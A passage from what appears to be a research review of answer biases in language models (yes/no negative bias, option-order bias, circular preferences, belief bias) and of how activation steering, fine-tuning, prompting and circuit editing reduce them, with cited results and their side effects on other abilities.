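| Model | Bias with "yes" first | Position pull | Word pull | Verdict pull with neutral labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.21 | −0.70 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.33 | −0.40 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | about −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5's bias comes almost entirely from the wording and order of the options. The model favours the word "no" and the option printed last. When "no" is printed first, these two preferences work against each other, and the total bias shrinks from −0.91 to −0.49. With neutral labels, the model has no clear preference for either verdict.

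GPT-5.6-Luna has the largest verdict pull of all the configurations, though it would seem nearly unbiased in an ordinary test with flipped questions. The effect also appeared with other pairs of labels, in all 15 tests across different reasoning settings, at +0.16 to +0.42. The ordinary test may miss it because a preference for the word "no" cancels the preference for affirming when the model has to answer "yes" or "no". The design can't confirm this, because the verdict pull could also be weaker with those words than with neutral labels.

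Every configuration had at least one pull whose 95 per cent interval excluded zero. Asking for more reasoning changed the mix of pulls but didn't reliably remove them, although Claude Opus 5 had only small pulls at its maximum reasoning setting. The intervals are fairly wide because the main comparison uses only 18 dilemmas, and repeated answers don't add to that number. Huang didn't compare base and tuned models or examine activations, so the three pulls are differences in behaviour whose mechanisms are still unknown.

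### Why flipped questions can give a mixed direction

A researcher could look for a yes-no direction by comparing activations when the model changes its decision after a flip with activations when it stays consistent. If separate mechanisms produce the three pulls, the resulting direction may be a mixture:

v = a₁v_word + a₂v_position + a₃v_verdict.

The weights would depend on the model and the prompts. In Sonnet 4.5, the word would probably have the largest weight. If "yes" always came first, the direction could also include a preference for the last option. Subtracting the direction from prompts with the opposite order could then push the answer the wrong way.

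A different problem would arise if two mechanisms cancelled out, because removing one would bias the answers. Suppose a model has no stance on a dilemma, the word "no" lowers the logit difference between "yes" and "no" by 1.5, and a preference for affirming raises it by 1.5. The model answers "yes" half the time to both questions, so b is zero. If an intervention removes only the effect of the word "no", the model answers "yes" 82 per cent of the time to both, and b rises to +0.64.

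To test for this, researchers could run every intervention on the crossed prompts and measure its effect on each pull separately. Intervening on a direction for the word "no" should reduce the pull toward that word in both printed orders and have little effect when the labels are A and B.

### Attention heads that favour negative answers

The most detailed internal work on this bias predates the crossed design. Yu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, turned reasoning problems into questions such as "What is 1+1? Is the answer 2?" and told the models to answer yes or no. Models often rejected correct answers. To find the heads involved, the researchers scored each one by

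Σ (attention to "Yes" + attention to "No") · ln(attention to "No" / attention to "Yes"),

summing over the tokens after the instruction. If a head gives 0.3 of its attention to "No" and 0.1 to "Yes" at one token, that token adds 0.4 × ln 3, or 0.44. A head that gives them 0.03 and 0.01 has the same preference but adds only 0.044, because it pays little attention to either word.

The highest-scoring heads overlapped by 74 to 80 per cent across general knowledge, mathematics and logic. The total score over all heads correlated with the model's confidence in negative answers at 0.36 to 0.63. These results make the heads plausible causes of negative answers, but attention to "No" doesn't by itself show that a head causes the answer. The instruction always listed "Yes" before "No", so some heads may have been attending to whichever option came last.

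The researchers then fine-tuned up to 30 of these heads, one at a time. They changed only the weights that determine where each head attends. The training questions were ones whose answers the model knew but had wrongly rejected, so the target was always "Yes". Training stopped when the attention scores fell too far. Some of the results, in per cent, were:

| Model and task | Accuracy | Correct proposals accepted | Accepted proposals that were correct |
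|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, general knowledge | 87.1 → 87.7 | 79.5 → 87.5 | 91.9 → 86.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, multi-step facts | 72.0 → 75.7 | 55.5 → 68.3 | 85.9 → 81.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, school mathematics | 53.7 → 54.5 | 33.6 → 83.8 | 58.7 → 53.1 |
| Mistral-7B, school mathematics | 50.1 → 51.2 | 16.3 → 78.2 | 51.8 → 50.9 |

On the factual questions, tuning made Llama accept more correct answers and slightly improved its accuracy. On the mathematics questions, its accuracy stayed close to chance, and tuning replaced a lean towards "no" with a lean towards "yes". About half of the proposed mathematics answers were correct, so the figures imply that Llama's share of "yes" answers rose from roughly 30 to 80 per cent. A measure that counted only wrongly rejected answers would have recorded this shift as a large improvement.

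Across four models and five tasks, accuracy rose in 14 of the 20 cases, with changes ranging from −1.5 to +5.8 percentage points. On versions of three tasks that didn't ask for yes or no, accuracy changed by at most 0.8 points, so the edit did little damage to the models' ability to do those tasks. Yu and colleagues also report that tuning random heads gave worse results, which supports their choice of heads. They didn't test whether activating the heads creates the bias, or whether base models have the same heads.

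Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models each question in a yes-or-no form and as a choice between two statements. Models generally leaned more towards the negative answer in the yes-or-no form, especially when they lacked the relevant knowledge. On questions where they lacked that knowledge, the bias score was positive in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset.

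In three of the four models, labelling the options "(A) Yes" and "(B) No" usually reduced the bias and improved a combined measure of precision and recall. With these labels, the prompt still contains the word "No" but the model doesn't have to produce it, so the bias may depend partly on the final step that produces the word, and not only on the attention heads that attend to it. Supplying relevant information and allowing "I don't know" also generally reduced the bias, although allowing "I don't know" made models withhold some answers they had previously got right. Step-by-step reasoning usually increased the bias.

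Song and colleagues measured the attention score under these conditions. The score fell when they supplied relevant information, and fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning. These results link the heads to missing knowledge, but they don't establish causation because the researchers didn't intervene on the heads. They leave the role of training to future research.

### Option order

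Models can also favour an option because of its letter or place in a list. *Anchored Answers* (2024) traced a preference for option A in four sizes of GPT-2. In each size, the main attention heads involved were close to the final layer. In one example from the smallest model, the last token before the answer attended more to "A" than to the correct letter, "B". The study also edited vectors in the MLP blocks. After one edit in GPT-2 Medium, the ten tokens that the vector promoted most included B, C and D but not A. GPT-2 is a base model, so this kind of bias doesn't require instruction tuning. The order effects in the base version of Llama-3-8B also suggest this.

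Choi and colleagues' method, cited in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026), prunes "bias nodes", units in the network that contribute to a preference for certain letters. *CogBias* includes steering against option-order bias. To judge any such intervention, a researcher needs to know whether it makes answers more stable or only spreads them more evenly among the letters.

Ok and colleagues show that a common bias score combines these two effects. They ask each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appears in every position. If the score is the standard deviation of how often the model chooses each letter, then

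bias score = flip rate × positional skew.

The flip rate is the share of questions where the model's choice changes between rotations. Positional skew is the standard deviation of the letter shares, calculated on only the questions where the choice changes. When the model always chooses the same option, the question contributes equally to every letter, so it can't create a preference for one.

Two models can have the same score even if one changes its choice on four times as many questions as the other. Suppose each question has four options. A model that changes its choice on 20 per cent of questions, and always picks A on those, has a skew of 0.433 and a score of 0.087. Another model changes its choice on 80 per cent of questions. Across the presentations of those questions, it picks A 43.75 per cent of the time and each other letter 18.75 per cent of the time. Its skew is 0.108, and its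 score is also 0.087.

Across 41 base and tuned models and 12 benchmarks, the flip rate was closely related to accuracy (correlation −0.95) and to the model's uncertainty between its two leading options. The skew mainly reflected a general preference for certain letters. Correcting the probabilities for that preference reduced the skew but left the flip rate almost unchanged. Combining each order with its reverse removed about a third of the flips, partly by making the model give the same wrong answer each time.

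These corrections changed only the output probabilities, but internal edits could have the same limitation. Pruning nodes that favour A could reduce the skew but leave the model uncertain between two options, so its answer would still change with their order. As with anchoring, researchers also need to measure accuracy, because a consistently wrong model would have a bias score of zero.

### Circular preferences

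Even when researchers control for option labels and order, a model's choices can be inconsistent. It may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The usual explanation is that the model has one ranking and makes random errors when comparing items. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this explanation in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, using seven open models and four sets of 50 items. The models judged which joke was funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life.

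If a model chooses from a single ranking with independent random errors, and it picks i over j and j over k at least half the time each, it should pick i over k at least as often as it made either of those choices. GPT-OSS 20B broke this rule when it chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly all combinations of model and task, violations exceeded what one noisy ranking would produce. Significant violations remained when the researchers fixed the prompt and the order of presentation.

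Several consistent rankings can together produce a circular one. Suppose a model answers a third of the time according to A > B > C, a third according to B > C > A, and a third according to C > A > B. It then prefers A to B two thirds of the time, B to C two thirds of the time, and C to A two thirds of the time. Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of this kind, in which

P(i over j) = Σ π_k · P_k(i over j),

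where π_k is the weight of ranking k and P_k allows for random choices within it. The mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did.

For the runaway-car dilemmas, the estimated number of rankings was 4.9 in DeepSeek-R1 14B, 3.9 in GPT-OSS 20B and 1.0 in Gemma 4 31B, compared with 2.6 in human data. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture needed only one ranking. The violations in those cases need another explanation, such as the model comparing different pairs on different attributes. Some models had several rankings for city populations or half-lives, where only one can be correct. These may reflect different rules of thumb rather than different values.

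In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments described by an expected return and a measure of risk, and found almost no circular preferences. The value a model attached to an investment could still change when the investment was moved to another position or when a third, clearly worse investment was added. These effects mostly changed the strength of a preference, and changed the choice only when the model was nearly indifferent. Circular preferences may have been rare because comparing two stated numbers gives a model less room to switch between criteria than comparing jokes or people.

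Chawla and colleagues describe the models' choices without claiming that separate rankings exist inside the network. This caution is reasonable because, when a model answers immediately, the same prompt produces the same activations each time. Randomness enters only when the software samples the answer, so the model can't have selected a different ranking beforehand in each sample. Changes in the prompt or the first sentences of the model's written reasoning could affect which ranking it follows. A researcher could look for a direction in the activations that predicts the ranking across many pairs of items, then test whether steering along it changes those choices together.

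If such a direction exists, steering could make the model follow one ranking more often. But the researcher would have to choose the ranking, because a circular preference has no neutral prompt whose answer could serve as the target, as the usual kind of bias does.

Steering along a direction could also remove the circularity without selecting any of the original rankings. In the three-ranking example, give the top item in each ranking 2 points, the next 1 and the last 0. Now suppose steering adds 1.5 points to A in every ranking. A then beats C every time. A still beats B two thirds of the time, and B still beats C equally often. The overall preferences become A > B > C, but the cycle is gone only because the steering favours A. In a moral dilemma, such steering would impose the researcher's choice on the model, and in a comparison of half-lives it could make the model consistently wrong.

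## Steering several biases at once and measuring lost abilities

Most steering experiments target one bias and check only a few other abilities. In *CogBias*, Huang and colleagues applied the same procedure to four families of bias in two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They also measured the effect on 25 other benchmarks and compared their steering directions with random ones.

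### Four families of bias

Judgement biases include anchoring and the sunk-cost effect, in which past spending makes people continue a failing project. Information-processing biases include preferring whichever of two texts comes first. Social biases are stereotyped answers to questions that the prompt leaves open. Response biases include choosing the first option in an opinion survey. Without steering, the order of two texts determined Llama's preference in 56 per cent of cases and Qwen's in 66 per cent. Both models chose the first survey option about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 36.8 per cent expected by chance.

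The steering directions came from the same pairs of prompts as the redesigned probes, which recommended a mental shortcut or warned against it. The first probes were almost perfectly accurate at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, which was one sign that they were only detecting an added instruction. The redesigned probes, which averaged 97.8 per cent accuracy, may have a similar problem. For judgement biases, their accuracy averaged 99.8 per cent over all 80 layers, so every layer, including the first, must have scored at least 85 per cent. These probes, and the steering directions with them, could still be picking up phrases such as "do not reliably predict".

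The researchers steered the models by subtracting a direction of length one at every token. They tried three early layers in each model and 31 strengths from 0 to 3. The best settings reduced the bias score, the share of responses that count as biased, by 26 to 32 per cent.

In Qwen, the best steering strengths were only 0.3 to 0.4 for social and response biases, but 3.0 for the other two families. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a difference between deep reasoning biases and shallower habits that come from alignment training. But 3.0 was the highest strength they tried in this search, and the difference was much smaller in Llama, where the best strengths ranged from 1.6 to 3.0. They also tested no base models, so the experiment can't show which biases come from fine-tuning.

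### The low cost belongs to weaker steering

Llama lost less than one percentage point on average across the 25 benchmarks. Qwen lost 19.0 points when steered against judgement biases and 10.8 when steered against information-processing biases. But these figures don't come from the settings that reduced bias by 26 to 32 per cent. For the benchmarks, the researchers used weaker steering, which also reduced bias less:

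| Family | Llama: strength | Llama: bias reduction | Llama: benchmark change | Qwen: strength | Qwen: bias reduction | Qwen: benchmark change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | 0.1 | 6.2% | +0.1 points | 2.2 | 13.5% | −19.0 points |
| Information processing | 0.1 | 4.7% | +0.3 points | 1.8 | 12.8% | −10.8 points |
| Social | 0.1 | 8.7% | −0.9 points | 0.1 | 14.3% | −0.3 points |
| Response | 0.1 | 7.1% | 0.0 points | 0.1 | 15.1% | −1.1 points |

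Llama's larger bias reductions required steering 16 to 30 times as strong as in the benchmark tests, so their effect on the model's other abilities is unknown. A preliminary experiment suggests that the loss could be severe. Accuracy on ten elementary questions, such as the capital of France, fell from 100 to 6.7 per cent at a strength of 0.5 and to zero at 1.0. The same experiment eliminated all measured bias, but only at strengths of 3 to 8, far above the level at which accuracy reached zero.

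As with the patch that removed the Knobe gap, scores on some benchmarks changed more than the average. Steering Qwen against judgement biases lowered its score on medical exam questions by 50.5 points. On some benchmarks, scores could hardly fall because the unsteered models already scored near zero, probably because of problems with the answer format. On one of these, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Qwen started at 1.5 per cent and gained about 21 points on average when steered, which makes its average loss across benchmarks look smaller.

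### Random directions reduce bias almost as much

The comparison with random directions used a strength of 1.5 for all four families in both models. On average, the learned directions lowered the bias score by 0.120 and the random ones by 0.113. None of the eight comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and random directions did better in three. Directions perpendicular to the learned ones also had statistically indistinguishable effects. A direction from a different family lowered the score by 0.13, compared with 0.14 for a direction from the same family.

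These results undercut the claim that the learned directions carry specific biases. The residual stream in these models has 8,192 dimensions, so a random direction typically overlaps with the learned one by about one ninetieth. If the reduction depended on moving the activations along the learned direction, a random vector of the same length should have about 1 per cent of the effect, but it had about 94 per cent. Most of the reduction must come from something that many disturbances of this size share.

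Steering may make the answers more random. The test for order bias presents two texts in both orders and counts a response as biased if the model picks the first-listed text both times. A model that chose at random would do this in 25 per cent of cases, compared with 56 and 66 per cent for the unsteered models. Random answers would also cut the share of first options in the surveys from 77 to 36.8 per cent. Both bias scores would therefore improve even if the model had stopped comparing the options.

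Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their control results are consistent with a general effect of disturbing the activations, a "broad basin" in which any sufficiently large change reduces bias. But they also argue that the learned directions capture some meaningful structure, because these directions did 1.6 per cent better overall. They suggest that the biases share a broad structure, citing the transfer between families and Llama and Qwen's similar responses to stronger steering.

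A shared structure could explain why directions work across families, but not why random directions work too. If any disturbance reduces bias, a shared structure isn't needed to explain either the transfer between families or the similar response in the two models. The cosine of 0.01 between the two models' directions is also uninformative, because separately trained models have no common coordinate system, so even the same concept would normally have unrelated directions in them.

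The result doesn't rule out a more specific direction for any of these biases. Steering clearly outperformed random controls in Raj's experiments, so it is possible to pass this test. Directions built from the models' biased and unbiased choices might do better than the *CogBias* directions, which come from instructions about a bias.

### How the effect changes with strength

Results from a single steering strength can be misleading even when the direction is specific. Suppose the logit difference for option A is −2 without steering and rises by 1 for each unit of strength. The probability of A is then 12 per cent at a strength of 0, 27 per cent at 1, 50 per cent at 2 and 73 per cent at 3. A researcher who tested only one strength would see no change in the preferred option at 1 but a reversal at 3.

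In *CBMAS*, Ismail, Kuang and colleagues (2026) therefore varied the steering strength in small steps and used the logit lens to follow the effect through the layers. They steered GPT-2 Small with a direction for giving reassuring replies. When they added the direction at the first layer, the logit difference one layer later rose steeply with strength, but most of this effect had disappeared by the final layer. When they added it at a later layer and measured three layers further on, the logit difference again rose with strength, while random and perpendicular directions had almost no effect.

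These controls look much better than those in *CogBias*, but the direction may still represent the letter A rather than reassurance. The reassuring reply was always option A, and the direction came from comparing prompts that ended in "I choose (A)" with prompts that ended in "I choose (B)". Swapping the options would test this possibility, which comparing the direction with random ones can't do.

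The researchers also found that steering barely changed the model's overall predictions at the final layer, and they take this as evidence that steering preserved fluency. It could equally mean that steering had little effect on the answer. Measurements at middle layers can overstate an intervention's effect.

### Models trained to reason

In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Llama-8B. DeepSeek made the second model by reasoning distillation, training Llama on reasoning written by its larger model R1. The benchmark has 470 items on 11 biases, including framing and neglect of base rates, and measures how often a model gives the tempting wrong answer.

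Steering controlled the instruction-tuned Llama well on the three kinds of item where the models were most vulnerable. Llama gave the tempting answer 31 per cent of the time at a strength of +5 and 69 per cent at −5, with steady changes in between and no incoherent replies. This is better evidence for a specific direction than the *CogBias* results, because a general disturbance would be unlikely to lower the rate under positive steering and raise it under negative steering.

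The same procedure had little effect on R1-Distill. The researchers tried four layers, including the one where a probe best detected the bias, and found only small changes with no consistent trend. At the last layer, for example, the rate varied by 5 percentage points across all steering strengths. This is another case where a probe could detect the bias from the activations but steering didn't control it.

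The steering may have failed because the direction came from activations before the model began its reply. Liu and Sreedhar found that the separation between biased and unbiased cases changed as the model wrote out its reasoning. The steering may also have been too weak for this model. In a further test, steering around the final answer hardly changed the model's predictions. Liu and Sreedhar limit their conclusion to adding a fixed direction at a fixed scale, and don't rule out steering that adapts to the model, changes during the reply or acts on several layers.

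Reasoning models may also need less steering against some biases. Across the whole benchmark, R1-Distill gave the tempting answer 25.5 per cent of the time, compared with 33.2 per cent for the instruction-tuned Llama. The reasoning version of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 gave it 0.4 per cent of the time, compared with 19.6 per cent for the instruction-tuned version. A lower rate doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers, because a model can make other mistakes.

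*Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) found the opposite pattern for a social bias. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B gave the prejudiced answer "criminal" a probability of 0.8 per cent, while its distilled counterpart gave it 58.6 per cent. For Qwen, the figures were 16.4 and 95.7 per cent. The paper suggests that distillation altered the mechanisms that suppress the bias. However, DeepSeek started from Meta's base model rather than its instruction-tuned one, so the distilled Llama may never have learned that suppression. The test also measured the probability of an immediate answer, and these models might answer differently after reasoning.

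### Belief bias and logical validity

Belief bias is better suited to steering because every argument has a correct answer, and researchers can vary an argument's logic and the plausibility of its conclusion independently.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten instruction-tuned models on short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B recognised every valid argument with a true conclusion but only 60.9 per cent of those with a false one. It rejected 98.0 per cent of invalid arguments with a false conclusion but only 67.5 per cent of those with a true one. The content effect is the average of the two gaps:

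[(100 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)] / 2 = 34.8 points.

The researchers built a validity direction from arguments that the model called valid or invalid, and a truth direction from statements that it called true or false. In their two main models, the cosine similarity between these directions was 0.48 to 0.64. The validity direction had cosine similarities of only −0.17 to 0.13 with directions for harmlessness and for whether one category contains another. In some late layers, steering with the truth direction changed judgements of validity, and steering with the validity direction changed judgements of truth. Content effects also tended to be larger for models and prompts whose validity and truth directions were more similar.

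This supports the idea that the models confuse validity with truth, but the directions may also overlap partly because "valid" and "true" both express approval of a text, unlike the answers in the comparison tasks. Testing another kind of approval, such as judging a sentence grammatical, would help separate the two explanations. The overlap also can't be the only cause of the content effect, because written reasoning reduced the effect to 9.6 points in Qwen but didn't significantly change how similar the directions were across the models.

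To reduce the content effect, Bertolazzi and colleagues subtracted the average activation in the truth task from the average in the validity task, and added 1.5 times the difference at layer 43. In Qwen2.5-32B, the effect fell from 34.8 to 7.2 points, but accuracy rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent. If the four kinds of argument count equally, accuracy rose from 64 to about 79 per cent where logic and plausibility conflicted, and fell from 99 to about 86 per cent where they agreed. Steering therefore mostly spread the errors more evenly. Having the model write out its reasoning raised accuracy to 94.6 per cent.

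### Choosing the direction of steering for each argument

In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a direction from the difference between activations that led to correct answers and those that led to wrong ones. Adding it generally improved accuracy on invalid arguments, and subtracting it improved accuracy on valid ones. The direction therefore seems to shift the model's answer between "invalid" and "valid" rather than improve its reasoning.

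A fixed strength can still help if a model leans too far one way. In Llama-3.2-1B, it raised accuracy from 58.2 to 73.6 per cent and reduced the content effect, which they calculate differently, from 44.0 to 6.4. Without examples in the prompt, however, no fixed strength helped Llama-3.2-3B or Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers therefore developed K-CAST, which works in three steps:

1. Save the activations for a set of training arguments, each labelled valid or invalid.
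2. For a new argument, find the saved activations that are most similar to its own.
3. Subtract the steering direction if most of these belong to valid arguments, and add it otherwise.

K-CAST raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 77.8 to 92.6 per cent and lowered its content effect from 17.5 to 4.0. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy stayed at 85.3 per cent and the content effect fell from 7.1 to 5.2, so the 15-point gain in Llama-3.2-3B is the best result for one model and not typical.

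The second step classifies the argument as valid or invalid, which already predicts the answer, and the third step pushes the model towards that prediction. With strong enough steering, the model would just repeat the classifier's prediction, so the fair comparison is with the accuracy of the classifier alone. The improvement still suggests that Llama's activations contain information about validity that its answers don't fully reflect. Gated steering against sycophancy was harder because the gate had to judge answers on all kinds of subjects.

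Valentino and colleagues measured side effects only for steering with a fixed strength, in three other models. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so an increase is a loss. ProntoQA tests multi-step deduction, and Rulebreakers tests whether a model recognises where formal logic conflicts with common sense:

| Model | Perplexity in English | ProntoQA accuracy | Rulebreakers accuracy |
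|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +2.0% | 49.6 → 53.6% | 40.2 → 38.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | +8.6% | 62.2 → 52.2% | 92.0 → 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +4.0% | 53.6 → 56.4% | 88.2 → 88.2% |

The side effects were small in Llama and Qwen, but Gemma lost 10 points on another logic test. K-CAST could have different effects because it would add or subtract the direction even when the prompt contained no argument to classify.

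*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more basic loss of ability. Steering against belief bias preserved fluency at moderate strengths, but performance on factual questions dropped sharply as the steering suppressed the meaning of the text. Formal logic tasks were often less affected. To judge whether an argument is valid, a model must ignore whether "some dogs are cats" is plausible, but it needs that knowledge to say whether the statement is true. This kind of steering is therefore suitable only when the user wants a judgement of logical form.

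### Comparing the cost with prompting and fine-tuning

The same paper compared steering with fine-tuning and written reasoning, using an accuracy score with a penalty for belief bias. For arguments in English, the scores were:

| Model | Steering | Fine-tuning | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0 | 98.6 | 81.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.3 | 98.8 | 69.9 |

Fine-tuning did slightly better than steering, while written reasoning did much worse. Bertolazzi and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning outperformed steering. Their main models were larger, and one had special training in reasoning, which may explain why writing out the steps helped more there.

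Steering did better in a study of social bias. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2026) built eight directions for biases such as age, gender and race bias. They compared steering with prompting, fine-tuning and Self-Debias, which relies on the model's ability to recognise bias. Steering always improved on prompting and Self-Debias, and it outperformed fine-tuning in 12 of 17 evaluations. It also changed MMLU scores the least of the four methods.

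The average improvement was 12.8 per cent on the benchmark used to build and tune the directions, 8.3 per cent on a second benchmark and 1 per cent on a third. The benefit may therefore depend heavily on how closely new questions resemble the tuning data. Steering that has little effect on MMLU scores may still damage other abilities, since Qwen's losses in *CogBias* varied widely between benchmarks.

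Prompting changes a model's answers only when the instruction is present, but it can make the targeted judgements worse. In *CogBias*, telling the models that the survey options were in random order raised a measure of independence from position by 40.5 points, but instructions to consider only objective facts lowered accuracy on judgement biases by 4.4 points. Accuracy fell most, from 42.8 to 21.8 per cent, on questions about hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to undervalue later rewards. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend prompts for social and response biases and careful use of steering for the others, though their random-direction results make the recommendation to steer hard to support.

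Editing a circuit might seem likely to cause less damage than adding a vector to the whole residual stream. Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, tested this with biases about nationality and gender. They used edge attribution patching to find the important connections, then replaced the activations along them with those from a second prompt, such as one with the nationality removed. The table shows the effect on bias and on two other tasks, judging whether sentences are grammatical and recognising names:

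| Model and bias | Bias | Grammar | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, nationality | −35.9% | −22.6% | −20.4% |
| GPT-2 Large, nationality | +8.9% | −3.1% | −6.0% |
| Llama-2, nationality | −9.2% | −2.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2, nationality, reworded prompt | −35.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2, gender | −28.8% | −5.7% | −6.3% |

The smallest model lost much of both abilities, and in GPT-2 Large the edit increased the bias it was meant to remove. But with the reworded nationality prompt, editing Llama-2 removed about a third of its bias with almost no loss of ability. The two wordings of that prompt shared few important connections, which suggests that an edit made for one might not work for the other.

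Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, studied a tendency to continue sentences about "us" more positively than sentences about "them" in four base models, including Llama-3-8B. Patching the highest-scoring connections reduced this bias more than patching the same number of random ones, so this intervention passes a test that the *CogBias* directions fail. Patching the highest-scoring connections also substantially lowered performance on grammar, commonsense continuations and ordinary text prediction, because the models use these connections for much more than the bias.

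Both studies also found that fine-tuning changed which connections were important, even when the training data was the works of Shakespeare. Chandna and colleagues report that this training left the bias unchanged. A difference between the circuits of a base model and its fine-tuned version therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning altered the bias. A developer who had edited one version would also have to find the important connections again in the next.
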